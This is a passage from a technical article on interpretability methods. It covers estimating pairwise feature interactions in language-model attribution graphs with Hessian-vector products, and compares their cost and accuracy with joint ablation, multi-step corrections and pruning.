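5. Differentiate that number with respect to $s$.

Because $v$ is constant, the last step gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\sum_j g_j v_j \;=\; \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}\,v_j \;=\; \sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j$$

Each derivative with respect to a scaling variable brings out a factor of that feature's activation. The entries are therefore already the pair terms $P_{ij}$ defined earlier, with the self terms on the diagonal. In PyTorch, steps 2 to 5 take a few lines, where `run_with_scales` stands for the modified forward pass:

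```python
s = torch.ones(n, requires_grad=True)
F = run_with_scales(model, prompt, s)
g, = torch.autograd.grad(F, s, create_graph=True)
Pv, = torch.autograd.grad(g @ v, s, retain_graph=True)
```

`create_graph` keeps the gradient differentiable. `retain_graph` lets the last line run again with another vector without repeating the forward pass or the first gradient.

Pearlmutter started from a finite difference, which approximates $Pv$ by subtracting the gradient at $s$ from the gradient at $s + rv$ and dividing by a small number $r$. The result approaches $Pv$ as $r$ shrinks, but rounding errors grow because the two gradients become nearly equal. Pearlmutter avoided this by differentiating each equation of the gradient computation with respect to $r$, which gives the limit exactly. The finite difference is still a useful fallback for software that can't differentiate twice. If $v$ selects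 one feature and $r = -1$, the finite difference amounts to the Deep Feature Interaction Maps described earlier.

### Each product gives one row

If $v$ is 1 for feature $j$ and 0 for all others, the sum $\sum_k P_{ik} v_k$ reduces to $P_{ij}$, so a single product returns the pair terms of feature $j$ with every other active feature, along with its self term. Pearlmutter points out that such a vector extracts one column of the Hessian, which is also a row because the matrix is symmetric. Repeating this for each of the $n$ features gives the whole matrix. Every pair term then appears twice, once in each feature's row, and if the two values differ by more than rounding error, there is a bug.

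One Hessian-vector product gives the terms between component $j$ and all its partners, so $n$ products cover every pair. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives a figure on the order of $n^2$ products for the off-diagonal terms, which is right if each product is used for only one pair. To get all the terms for $j$, the investigator uses a vector $v$ with $\delta_j$ in the block for $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The product returns $H_{ij}\delta_j$ for every $i$, and taking the dot product with $\delta_i$ gives the pair's term without another pass through the model. Most of the components in that paper are attention heads, whose changes $\delta_i$ are vectors instead of single numbers, but the number of products is the same.

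The standard theory of automatic differentiation predicts that a gradient takes about as long as two evaluations of the function, and a Hessian-vector product about as long as four. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts measured the actual times on an Nvidia A100. In JAX, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient for an image network, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* measured a ratio of 2.8 to 2.9 on GPT-2 and two Pythia models. A cautious range for each product is therefore two to five gradients, or 4 to 10 forward passes.

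| For 5,000 features and one output | Exhaustive joint ablation | Hessian-vector products |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | 12,502,501 forward passes | 5,000 products |
| Equivalent forward passes | 12,502,501 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Time at 100 forward passes a second | 34.7 hours | 3 to 8 minutes |

The Hessian-vector products take 250 to 625 times less compute than the ablations. However, they only give a second-order approximation of the interaction at the intact prompt, while the ablations measure the interaction itself.

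### An example with three features

Let $F = 3ab - ac + b^2$, with activations $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3$. Written in the scaling variables,

$$F(s) = 6 s_a s_b - 6 s_a s_c + s_b^2$$

and the intact output is 1. The gradient is

$$g = (6 s_b - 6 s_c,\;\; 6 s_a + 2 s_b,\;\; -6 s_a)$$

which equals (0, 8, −6) at the intact prompt. To get the row for feature $a$, differentiate the first entry of $g$, which gives (0, 6, −6). The other two entries give the other rows:

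$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 & -6 \\ 6 & 2 & 0 \\ -6 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ablation confirms the term for $a$ and $b$. The output is 1 without $a$, −6 without $b$ and 0 without both, so the interaction is 1 − 1 + 6 + 0 = 6. The match is exact because this function has no terms above second order.

Feature $a$ has a first-order attribution of 0, and ablating it leaves the output at 1, yet it belongs to both interacting pairs. It raises the effect of $b$ by as much as it lowers the effect of $c$.

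### A separate Hessian for every target

An attribution graph must also include the interactions on each of its features. The algorithm measures those on a target feature $t$ when $F$ is set to the target's preactivation $h_t$. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the direct contribution of an earlier feature is its activation times a fixed number, so it adds nothing to the Hessian of $h_t$. Any pair terms must come from the attention, normalisation and MLPs between the sources and the target.

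Software for ordinary attribution graphs, such as the library *CLT-Forge* (2026), blocks gradients through the nonlinearities, so the investigator has to remove those blocks before computing pair terms.

The gradient in step 3 has to start from a single number, so each target needs its own set of products. With 5,000 sources and 5,000 targets, this requires 25 million products, twice the number of joint ablations. One ablation run gives the new activation of every downstream feature, so extra targets require no extra runs.

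Hessian-vector products therefore take less compute than joint ablation only up to a break-even point somewhere between 250 and 625 targets. For 20 targets, the 100,000 products take as much compute as 400,000 to 1 million forward passes, or about one to three hours at the assumed speed. Only earlier features can influence a target, which removes about half of the products if the features are spread evenly over the layers.

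Forward-mode differentiation also needs on the order of $n^2$ passes. Each pass computes the second derivative for one pair of sources at every target, so every pair needs its own pass. The full table has on the order of $n^3$ entries, and a pass in either direction returns about $n$ of them.

One Hessian-vector product can cover several targets if the investigator differentiates a weighted sum of their preactivations, $\sum_t u_t h_t$. Equal weights would let interactions of opposite sign on different targets cancel. If each weight is instead chosen at random from +1 and −1, the squared result for each pair equals, on average, the sum of its squared pair terms over all targets. Fifty random sets of weights and 5,000 sources need 250,000 products, which is 1% of the number needed to treat each target separately. The result shows which pairs matter to at least one target, but not which target.

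### Summaries from a few products

Choosing $v$ differently gives a summary of all pairs from far fewer than $n$ products. The simplest choice is a vector of ones, which moves every feature at once. Entry $i$ of the result is

$$P_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} P_{ij}$$

This is the self term of feature $i$ plus its net interaction with all other features. In the example, the result is (0, 8, −6). Subtracting the self terms leaves (0, 6, −6). The entry for feature $a$ is 0 because its two pair terms cancel, so the summary hides the feature with the most interactions. (The result equals the gradient here only because every term in this $F$ is of second degree.)

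The same mixing affects a shortcut in an appendix to *When Attribution Patching Lies*. The shortcut computes one Hessian-vector product along the combined change of all components, then takes each component's correction from its own part of the result. By the formula above, that part contains half of the component's self term and half of its pair terms with all the others. But the paper defines the correction for a component patched alone, which contains only the self term. The shortcut matches this definition only if each component's pair terms add up to zero.

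Cancellation is less of a problem with smaller groups. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector with ones for one group of features and zeros elsewhere gives each feature's net interaction with that group. The result contains no self terms for features outside the group. For the five groups in the Dallas graph, five products would give the net interaction between every pair of groups. Interactions with opposite signs can still cancel within a group.

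Random signs avoid systematic cancellation. *Stochastic Matrix-Free Equilibration* (2016) describes the method for a general matrix that is available only through products. Let each entry of a vector $z$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Squaring entry $i$ of $Pz$ gives

$$\Big(\sum_j P_{ij} z_j\Big)^2 = \sum_j P_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} P_{ij} P_{ik}\, z_j z_k$$

Every product $z_j z_k$ in the last sum is equally likely to be −1 or +1, so the sum averages to zero, leaving only the squared size of the row. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) derives the same estimator, averaged over several random vectors, from the diagonal of the product of the matrix and its transpose.

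For three features there are only four sign vectors that differ by more than an overall sign, so the average can be worked out in full:

| Signs of $a$, $b$, $c$ | $Pz$ | Squared entries |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0, 8, −6 | 0, 64, 36 |
| + + − | 12, 8, −6 | 144, 64, 36 |
| + − + | −12, 4, −6 | 144, 16, 36 |
| + − − | 0, 4, −6 | 0, 16, 36 |
| Average | | 72, 40, 36 |

Feature $a$ now comes first, with 36 + 36 = 72. The 40 for feature $b$ includes 4 from its self term. The same products can estimate the self terms, because entry $i$ of $Pz$ times $z_i$ averages to $P_{ii}$. For $b$, the four values are 8, 8, −4 and −4, which average 2.

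With $m$ random vectors, the standard deviation of a row's estimated squared size is at most $\sqrt{2/m}$ times the true value, whatever the number of features. This bound is 20% for 50 vectors and 10% for 200. Among 5,000 rows, some estimates from 50 vectors will be wrong by more than half. The estimates are accurate enough to find the features with large interactions, but they don't show which features these interact with, or with what sign. A row with one pair term of 1 has the same size as a row with 100 pair terms of 0.1. To distinguish these cases, the investigator can compute each of the largest rows exactly with one more Hessian-vector product.

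*Curvature Propagation Appendix* proves that the squared entries of $Pz$, summed over all rows, equal on average the sum of all squared entries of the matrix, which is 148 in the example. A few products can therefore show how large the second-order terms are overall before anyone computes the thousands of products needed to find them, although the total includes the self terms.

Low-rank methods look for groups of features that interact in the same pattern. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, survey methods that multiply a large matrix by a few random vectors and recover its main directions from the results. For a symmetric matrix $P$, one version works as follows:

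1. Multiply $P$ by $k$ random vectors.
2. Turn the $k$ results into perpendicular vectors of length 1, and make these the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. Multiply $P$ by the columns of $Q$ and compute the small matrix $B = Q^\top P Q$.
4. Use $Q B Q^\top$ as the approximation to $P$.

This takes $2k$ products, so 100 products give an approximation with 50 directions. Epperly and colleagues also explain that the vectors should be random because, for any fixed set of vectors, there is some matrix whose important directions barely overlap with them, as happened with the vector of ones and feature $a$.

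The approximation can be poor for individual pairs, even when it captures almost all of the matrix. The example matrix has eigenvalues of about 9.07, −8.05 and 0.99, so the best approximation with two directions keeps 99% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. But its pair term for $b$ and $c$ is −0.49, when the true value is 0.

Low-rank methods also favour broad patterns over isolated pairs. A group of 100 features in which every pair has a term of 0.01 produces an eigenvalue of 0.99, while a single isolated pair with a term of 0.5 produces eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5. The method therefore finds the group first, although the single pair's term is 50 times as large as any in the group. If a graph had 1,000 separate pairs of similar strength, capturing them would take 2,000 directions, and computing the rows one at a time would be a better use of the same passes. A language model's interactions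 may not follow a few broad patterns, so the approximation needs a test. The simplest test is to multiply $P$ by a new random vector and compare the result with $QBQ^\top$ times the same vector.

### Features in different layers

The same algorithm works for features in different layers because automatic differentiation follows every path from each feature's insertion point to the output. A cross-layer feature has one scaling variable, which multiplies its contributions at every layer.

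Keeping every activation constant in step 1 is a choice. In the earlier chain, where feature $i$ drives feature $j$ and $j$ alone sets the output, that choice gives a pair term of 0, while ablation with recomputation gives an interaction of 1. To match the ablation, the software must rerun the transcoder's encoder in step 2 and use the recomputed activation of $j$. The output is then $s_i s_j$, which has a pair term of 1.

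This second version keeps every encoder in the computation graph, so it needs more memory. The encoder's threshold has zero second derivative, but this is not a problem because at $s = 1$ only the encoder's first derivative enters the pair term.

### Memory, batching and attention kernels

The scaling variables take almost no space. For Gemma-2-2B, whose internal vectors have 2,304 entries, the decoder directions of 5,000 features occupy 46 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Cross-layer transcoders need a direction for every layer a feature writes to, which can take up to 26 times as much memory in this model. Most of the memory goes to the computation graph. In the benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a Hessian-vector product needed two to three times as much memory as a gradient. Differentiating backwards twice, as the code above does, stores intermediate values from both the forward pass and the gradient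 computation. Running the second differentiation forwards should avoid storing the gradient's intermediate values, but in the PyTorch tests it used almost as much memory as the backward method and was slower on the two transformers.

A short prompt leaves much of a graphics processor idle, so computing several products together usually saves time. A batch can hold several copies of the prompt, each with its own scaling variables and vector $v$. The copies don't influence one another, so differentiating the sum of their dot products returns a separate row for each copy. The copies can also have different targets, but memory use grows with the number of copies. For random vectors, Epperly and colleagues suggest that blocks of five to ten may be worthwhile for hardware reasons alone. At low precision, rounding error can swamp small pair terms. The experiments in *When Attribution Patching Lies*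 used 32-bit gradients throughout, even where the rest of the computation used fewer bits.

The code is most likely to fail at attention. Fast attention kernels avoid storing the full table of attention weights, and they usually support only one backward pass. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that none of the accelerated versions of PyTorch's standard attention function supports a second one. In a PyTorch forum thread titled *RuntimeError*, a user who tried to compute the Hessian of a GPT model got an error saying that the derivative of the flash-attention backward pass "is not implemented". Another user fixed this by writing attention as ordinary matrix products and a softmax. PyTorch's slower "math" version of attention also works.

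How much this fallback costs depends on the length of the prompt. Givans and colleagues wrote a kernel that computes the exact second backward pass without storing the full table, and timed it against the math version on a single attention layer with 12 heads and a batch of four:

| Tokens | Math version | FlashBoB kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.8 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 1,024 | 17.7 ms | 2.6 ms |
| 4,096 | 265.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
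| 8,192 | out of memory (80 GB) | 95.1 ms |

Most published attribution graphs explain prompts of tens of tokens, where the math version is good enough. On prompts of thousands of tokens, the computation may fit in memory only with the special kernel. In complete models, where attention is only part of the computation, the kernel made second-order steps 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the best alternative that fit in memory. For models whose attention heads share keys and values, such as the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, the released kernel accepts only 16-bit inputs, so very small pair terms on long prompts need checking against the math version on a shorter prompt.

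## When a second-order estimate can be trusted

Ablation removes a feature's whole activation, while a second derivative describes the output only close to the intact prompt. A pair term therefore predicts a joint ablation well only if the curvature stays roughly the same down to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a one-feature example where it doesn't, in which the output is $1 - e^{-5x}$ and $x = 1$. Removing the feature lowers the output by 0.993. But the output has almost levelled off at $x = 1$, so the first-order estimate of the drop is only 0.034, and adding the second-order term raises it to 0.118.

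### The remainder and the reliability score

Write $g_i$ for the first-order attribution of feature $i$ and $P_{ii}$ for its self term. The loss from removing the feature is

$$F - F(\text{without } i) = g_i - \tfrac12 P_{ii} + r_i$$

The remainder $r_i$ contains everything of third order and above. Its size is at most $L a_i^3/6$, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which the second derivative changes between $a_i$ and 0. If the derivatives stay the same, halving a feature's activation halves the first-order term, but reduces the self term to a quarter and this bound to an eighth. Second-order estimates are therefore most reliable for weakly active features.

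*When Attribution Patching Lies* uses this expansion to study activation patching. Because $L$ is not known exactly, the paper estimates it from the Hessian at three points along each change. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-and-prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound is not guaranteed, because three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest.

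The paper's reliability score compares the self term's contribution with the first-order estimate:

$$R_i = \frac{|P_{ii}|}{2\,|g_i|}$$

A score far below 1 suggests that the first-order estimate is adequate, and a score near 1 means that curvature could cancel or double that estimate. The levelling-off example scores 2.5, which correctly indicates that the first-order estimate is poor, but the second-order estimate is also poor.

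On 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on the score flagged 89% of the first-order estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had large errors, as did about 3% of the unflagged ones. Many of the false alarms probably come from components with tiny effects, for which the score divides by a number near zero. In each of the top three quartiles by effect size, the score ranked a bad estimate above a good one more than 97% of the time, compared with 70% overall.

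The score must use the curvature of the whole network from the component to the output. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two kinds of failure in first-order patching estimates, but its remedies, like other early ones, work locally. *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that network curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two (0.04). Correcting estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. The shape of a dictionary feature's own activation function is therefore a poor guide to whether its estimate is reliable.

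### Taking several steps

A long step can be split into $K$ short ones, with the first and second derivatives recomputed at the start of each. If the feature's scaling variable takes the values $s_k = 1 - k/K$, the estimated loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\frac{g_i(s_k)}{K} - \frac{P_{ii}(s_k)}{2K^2}\right]$$

where $g_i(s_k)$ and $P_{ii}(s_k)$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the scaling variable at that point. Each step leaves a remainder proportional to $1/K^3$, and there are $K$ steps, so the total error falls as $1/K^2$ on a smooth path. The levelling-off example, whose true loss is 0.993, approaches this rate:

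| Steps | Estimated loss | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.867 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 0.010 |

*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested the one-step and multi-step corrections on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the "Mary and John" sentences, the year comparisons and factual completion. The second prompt swapped the two names in the "Mary and John" sentences and replaced one token with a random one in the other tasks. The error below is the average over the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

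| Model and task | First order | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too expensive |

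For Pythia-410M on the names task, using one step more than doubled the error. The patches were so large that the second derivative at the starting point did not accurately describe the rest of the path. Using five steps removed the added error, but the result was only about four points better than the first-order estimate. If the whole error had fallen as $1/K^2$, five steps would have left an error of about 2%.

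The results on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. On these tasks, their estimates are within about half a point of each other but far from the measured effects. More steps would probably not close that gap, so curvature is unlikely to be its main cause.

When the correction works, it can change which components an investigator finds. Head L4H11 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest measured effect on the names task, but first-order patching ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and one correction step moved it to 12th.

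Correcting only the flagged components saves compute, but the benefit depends heavily on the threshold. On the names task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 captured 97% of the gain from correcting every head, at 28% of the cost. A threshold of 0.3 gave much less on other models:

| Model | Components flagged at 0.3 | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
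| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

Correcting every attention head in these models reduced the error by 72 to 90%. Part of the contrast with GPT-2 comes from the measure. Repairing a small share of components barely changes a median, while the GPT-2 figure is for the five most important heads. The same threshold flagged 40% of components in one Pythia-410M test and 7% in another, so investigators should calibrate it on their own components.

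### Dictionary features and self terms

*When Attribution Patching Lies* includes one test on dictionary features. It used sparse autoencoders on two layers of GPT-2 small and measured every feature with a non-negligible effect on 50 prompts from the names task.

| Layer | Features | First-order error | Corrected error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,476 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 | 81.5% |
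| 9 | 2,500 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 | 85.5% |

The correlation between first-order estimates and measured effects was already 0.9996 or higher, so the second-order correction could hardly change the ranking. First-order estimates probably work so well because a single feature is usually a small part of a layer's vector. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) also found that they work well for single features. In four combinations of model and dictionary, the gradient predicted the sign of a nonzero ablation effect in 91 to 97% of cases.

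These results provide little evidence about pairs, because the correction uses only self terms and the paper does not measure the terms between components. The self term can also be a small part of the curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a follow-up to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compares the two kinds of term for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the names task. For each head, it divides the combined size of the pair terms (the square root of their summed squares) by the size of the self term. The median ratio rose from 5.8 among 32 heads to 77.2 among all 1,152. Much of the rise comes from each head having more partners, but a typical pair term was still about 2.3 times the size of the self term.

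### The remainder for a pair

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) point out in *How does this interaction affect me?* that, for small changes, the four-output formula divided by the product of the two step sizes approximates the mixed second derivative. For a full ablation, the interaction can differ from the pair term, and the difference is the remainder for a pair.

The interaction averages that derivative over the rectangle described earlier, which in scaling variables is a square with sides of length 1. The average point lies half a unit from the intact corner in each direction, so to third order

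$$I_{ij} \approx P_{ij} - \tfrac12 F_{iij} - \tfrac12 F_{ijj}$$

Here $F_{iij}$ is the third derivative, taken twice with respect to $s_i$ and once with respect to $s_j$, evaluated at the intact prompt. Terms that involve only one feature cancel at every order, so a feature can have a large self term and still have accurate pair terms.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose

$$F = s_i + s_j + (1 - s_i)^2(1 - s_j)$$

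The last part is zero unless both features are at least partly removed, like a backup mechanism. The output is 2 with both features intact, 1 with either one removed, and 1 with both removed, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Yet the pair term and both self terms are 0 at the intact prompt. The first-order estimate for each feature is exact, and both reliability scores are 0. The interaction appears only in the third derivative $F_{iij}$, which is −2.

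For smooth functions, extra gradients can recover this third-order part. Let $D_{ij}$ be the drop in feature $i$'s first-order attribution when feature $j$ is removed, which is the quantity behind Deep Feature Interaction Maps. It equals $P_{ij} - \frac12 F_{ijj}$ to third order, and $D_{ji}$ equals $P_{ij} - \frac12 F_{iij}$. Therefore

$$I_{ij} \approx D_{ij} + D_{ji} - P_{ij}$$

with an error that starts at fourth order. In the backup example this gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct. One gradient with feature $j$ removed gives $D_{ij}$ for every $i$, so 5,000 features need 5,000 more gradients, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 forward passes. The formula is unsafe near thresholds. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$ it gives 2, when the interaction is 0.5.

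The multi-step method can be extended to pairs, but the extra steps are not worth taking. The extension estimates the joint loss along a path that shrinks both features, then subtracts it from the sum of the two separate losses. Every pair needs its own path, with several gradients and Hessian-vector products, whereas ablating both features together measures the joint loss exactly in one forward pass.

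### Jumps along the path

The $1/K^2$ rate assumes a smooth path. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the path has jumps. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They replaced one active expert in each of two or three layers and predicted the change in the score difference between two answers. Their second-order estimates include the pair terms between the edited layers, so this is a rare test of such terms in large models.

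| Average error with five steps | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers choose experts freely | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Later layers keep their original experts | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

The errors were below 0.4% of the average effect when the later choices were fixed, but about 51% on Qwen3.6 and 30% on Gemma 4 when those choices were free to change. Going from five steps to twenty barely helped, because a derivative on either side of a jump doesn't include the jump. The small errors with fixed choices are encouraging for pair terms in smooth models, but they are errors in the total effect of a joint change, and a small error in the total can still be large relative to the interaction.

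Dictionaries can cause similar jumps when the software recomputes their features after an ablation. A TopK dictionary keeps a fixed number of features, those with the largest preactivations, and sets all others to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied five pairs of such dictionaries on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. In 74 to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features the next dictionary kept. Reducing the feature's activation by only a tenth did so in 19 to 25% of cases. A prediction that works for a small change may therefore fail for an ablation.

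In one of these pairs, the standard graph's predictions of the next layer's activations had a median relative error of 0.739. Li reduced this to 0.121 by adding the predicted changes to all preactivations and selecting the top features again. But on subject-verb agreement, these more accurate activations gave worse predictions of the model's output. This is a reason to prefer the original model with adjustable feature contributions for measuring effects on the output, since the dictionary's selection doesn't affect the result there.

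### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues moved away from derivatives in their follow-up. Their method, Guided-AP, starts from first-order estimates for all neurons in a layer and then measures 256 neurons exactly:

1. Measure 64 neurons spread evenly over the range of estimated effects.
2. Take the median error of these estimates and add it as a correction to every unmeasured one.
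3. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

This works because many of the errors on a prompt have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time on measuring the largest estimates. A smaller comparison on the names task included the derivative methods, which corrected the 256 neurons with the largest estimates:

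| Method | Relative error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact measurement of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.2 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring every neuron exactly, so Hessian-vector products are often a poor use of compute for single components. They make more sense for pairs, because one product gives a feature's second-order terms with all its partners.

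Zhang and colleagues also found that one product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, more than the 4 to 10 forward passes assumed above. They ran the measurements in batches of 16 and the products one at a time, so batching the products might narrow the gap. At a ratio of 15, the 5,000 products for a full set of pair terms would take as much compute as 75,000 forward passes, still about 167 times less than exhaustive joint ablation. But for fewer than 15 partners of a feature, joint ablation takes less compute and is exact.

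The method has not yet been tested on sparse features, and it estimates only single effects. The need to compute the correction from a spread-out sample should still carry over to pairs. Using the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on one task. Reusing corrections across prompts is also risky. Corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task.

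### Checks before using pair terms

The first check is whether the code computes the derivatives correctly. *The Standardization Trap* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, computed Hessian-vector products with plain attention and compared them with finite differences of gradients from the fast attention kernel. Agreement for a few random vectors $v$ shows that the derivatives are right, but not that they predict the effects of ablations.

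To test that for a particular pair, reduce both features by a fraction $h$ instead of removing them, apply the four-output formula and divide by $h^2$. To third order the result is

$$\frac{I_{ij}(h)}{h^2} \approx P_{ij} - \frac h2\,(F_{iij} + F_{ijj})$$

so on a smooth function it should move steadily from the pair term towards the full interaction as $h$ grows. With both activations equal to 1, three of the functions used so far give:

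| Function | Pair term | $h = 0.25$ | $h = 0.5$ | Full ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup example | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the values stay constant across step sizes, the pair term can replace the ablation. A steady drift suggests a third-order effect, and erratic values suggest a threshold. Each step size takes three forward passes, so this check is suited to diagnosing a few pairs rather than screening all of them. Very small steps also need high numerical precision, because the formula subtracts nearly equal outputs.

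The most direct check is to compare pair terms with exact joint ablations on a random sample of pairs. The sample should cover the whole range of pair terms, including values near zero, because sampling only the largest terms would miss the backup and ReLU interactions. Testing 200 pairs takes at most 600 ablations, or six seconds at the assumed speed. Plotting measured interactions against pair terms shows whether the signs agree and whether the pair terms are consistently too large or too small.

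A small sample can't rule out rare failures. If 200 randomly chosen pairs with near-zero pair terms all have negligible interactions, we can be 95% confident that less than 1.5% of such pairs are exceptions. Among 12.5 million pairs, that could still mean almost 190,000 missed interactions.

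## Pruning features before pairs are formed

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so pruning features first can make exact measurement feasible. Keeping 700 of 5,000 features (14%) leaves about 2% of the pairs.

| Features kept | Pairs | Time for all joint ablations at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | 34.7 hours |
| 700 | 244,650 | 41 minutes |
| 200 | 19,900 | 3.3 minutes |

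If pruning leaves 200 features, an investigator can ablate every pair and doesn't need second-order estimates. But discarding a feature also discards every pair that includes it, up to 4,999 pairs in a graph of 5,000 features, and all later steps omit them.

### Influence thresholds and node caps

The usual pruning method ranks features by their direct and indirect influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total influence. To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same target. They then multiply these fractions along each path from a feature to the output and add up the products.

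*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final output and the edges that account for 95%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same 80% threshold for nodes but 98% for edges. The edge threshold makes the graph easier to read, but only the node threshold reduces the number of feature pairs.

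Suppose pruning keeps the 700 of 5,000 features that carry 80% of the influence. An average discarded feature then has about one twenty-fifth of the influence of an average kept one, so discarding any one of them looks safe, but the 4,300 discarded features together carry 20% of the influence.

A node cap keeps a fixed number of features, whatever share of the total influence they account for. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a cap of 7,500, and the software applies it by updating the influence ranking at intervals while it builds the graph. A cap that high still allows about 28 million pairs, so most of the reduction has to come from the 80% threshold applied afterwards. Thresholds can also leave many pairs. Birardi and Paulo's influence threshold left 1,182 features in their Dallas graph, which form 697,971 pairs.

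Taking absolute values in the influence calculation helps keep features whose effects cancel. In the earlier example $3ab - ac + b^2$, the two effects of feature $a$ cancel, so a ranking by gradient times activation would discard it. Path influence would keep it, provided the opposing effects pass through different edges.

A feature's influence also depends on the chosen output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs that explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Ablating the features found only in the graph for the predicted token changed that token on every prompt and lowered the score by 0.7. An investigator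 measuring interactions that affect an internal target therefore needs to prune features separately for that target.

### Pruning transcoder writes

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, score each active feature of a cross-layer transcoder by what it writes to later layers. For feature $f$ at position $t$, the score is

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\big)^\top \nabla_{h_s(t)} L$$

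Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference between the feature's activation on the prompt and on a corrupted version of it. $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector the feature writes at site $s$, and the gradient shows how the output measure $L$ responds to a change there. This is first-order attribution with a counterfactual baseline, summed over the places the feature writes to. One forward and one backward pass score every feature.

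They then kept the features with the largest absolute scores and compared the pruned replacement model with the original. On the "Mary and John" sentences, Gemma-2-2B averaged 5,190 active features per prompt and Llama-3.2-1B averaged 4,188. In the table, KL divergence measures how far the pruned model's output distribution is from the original's, with 0 for a perfect match. The effect recovered is the share of the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts that the kept features reproduce.

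| Features kept | Pairs | KL, Gemma | Effect recovered, Gemma | KL, Llama | Effect recovered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.91 | 29% | 1.33 | 27% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.74 | 39% | 1.13 | 34% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 0.52 | 55% | 0.85 | 43% |
| 400 | 79,800 | 0.30 | 74% | 0.53 | 58% |
| 800 | 319,600 | 0.15 | 90% | 0.22 | 76% |

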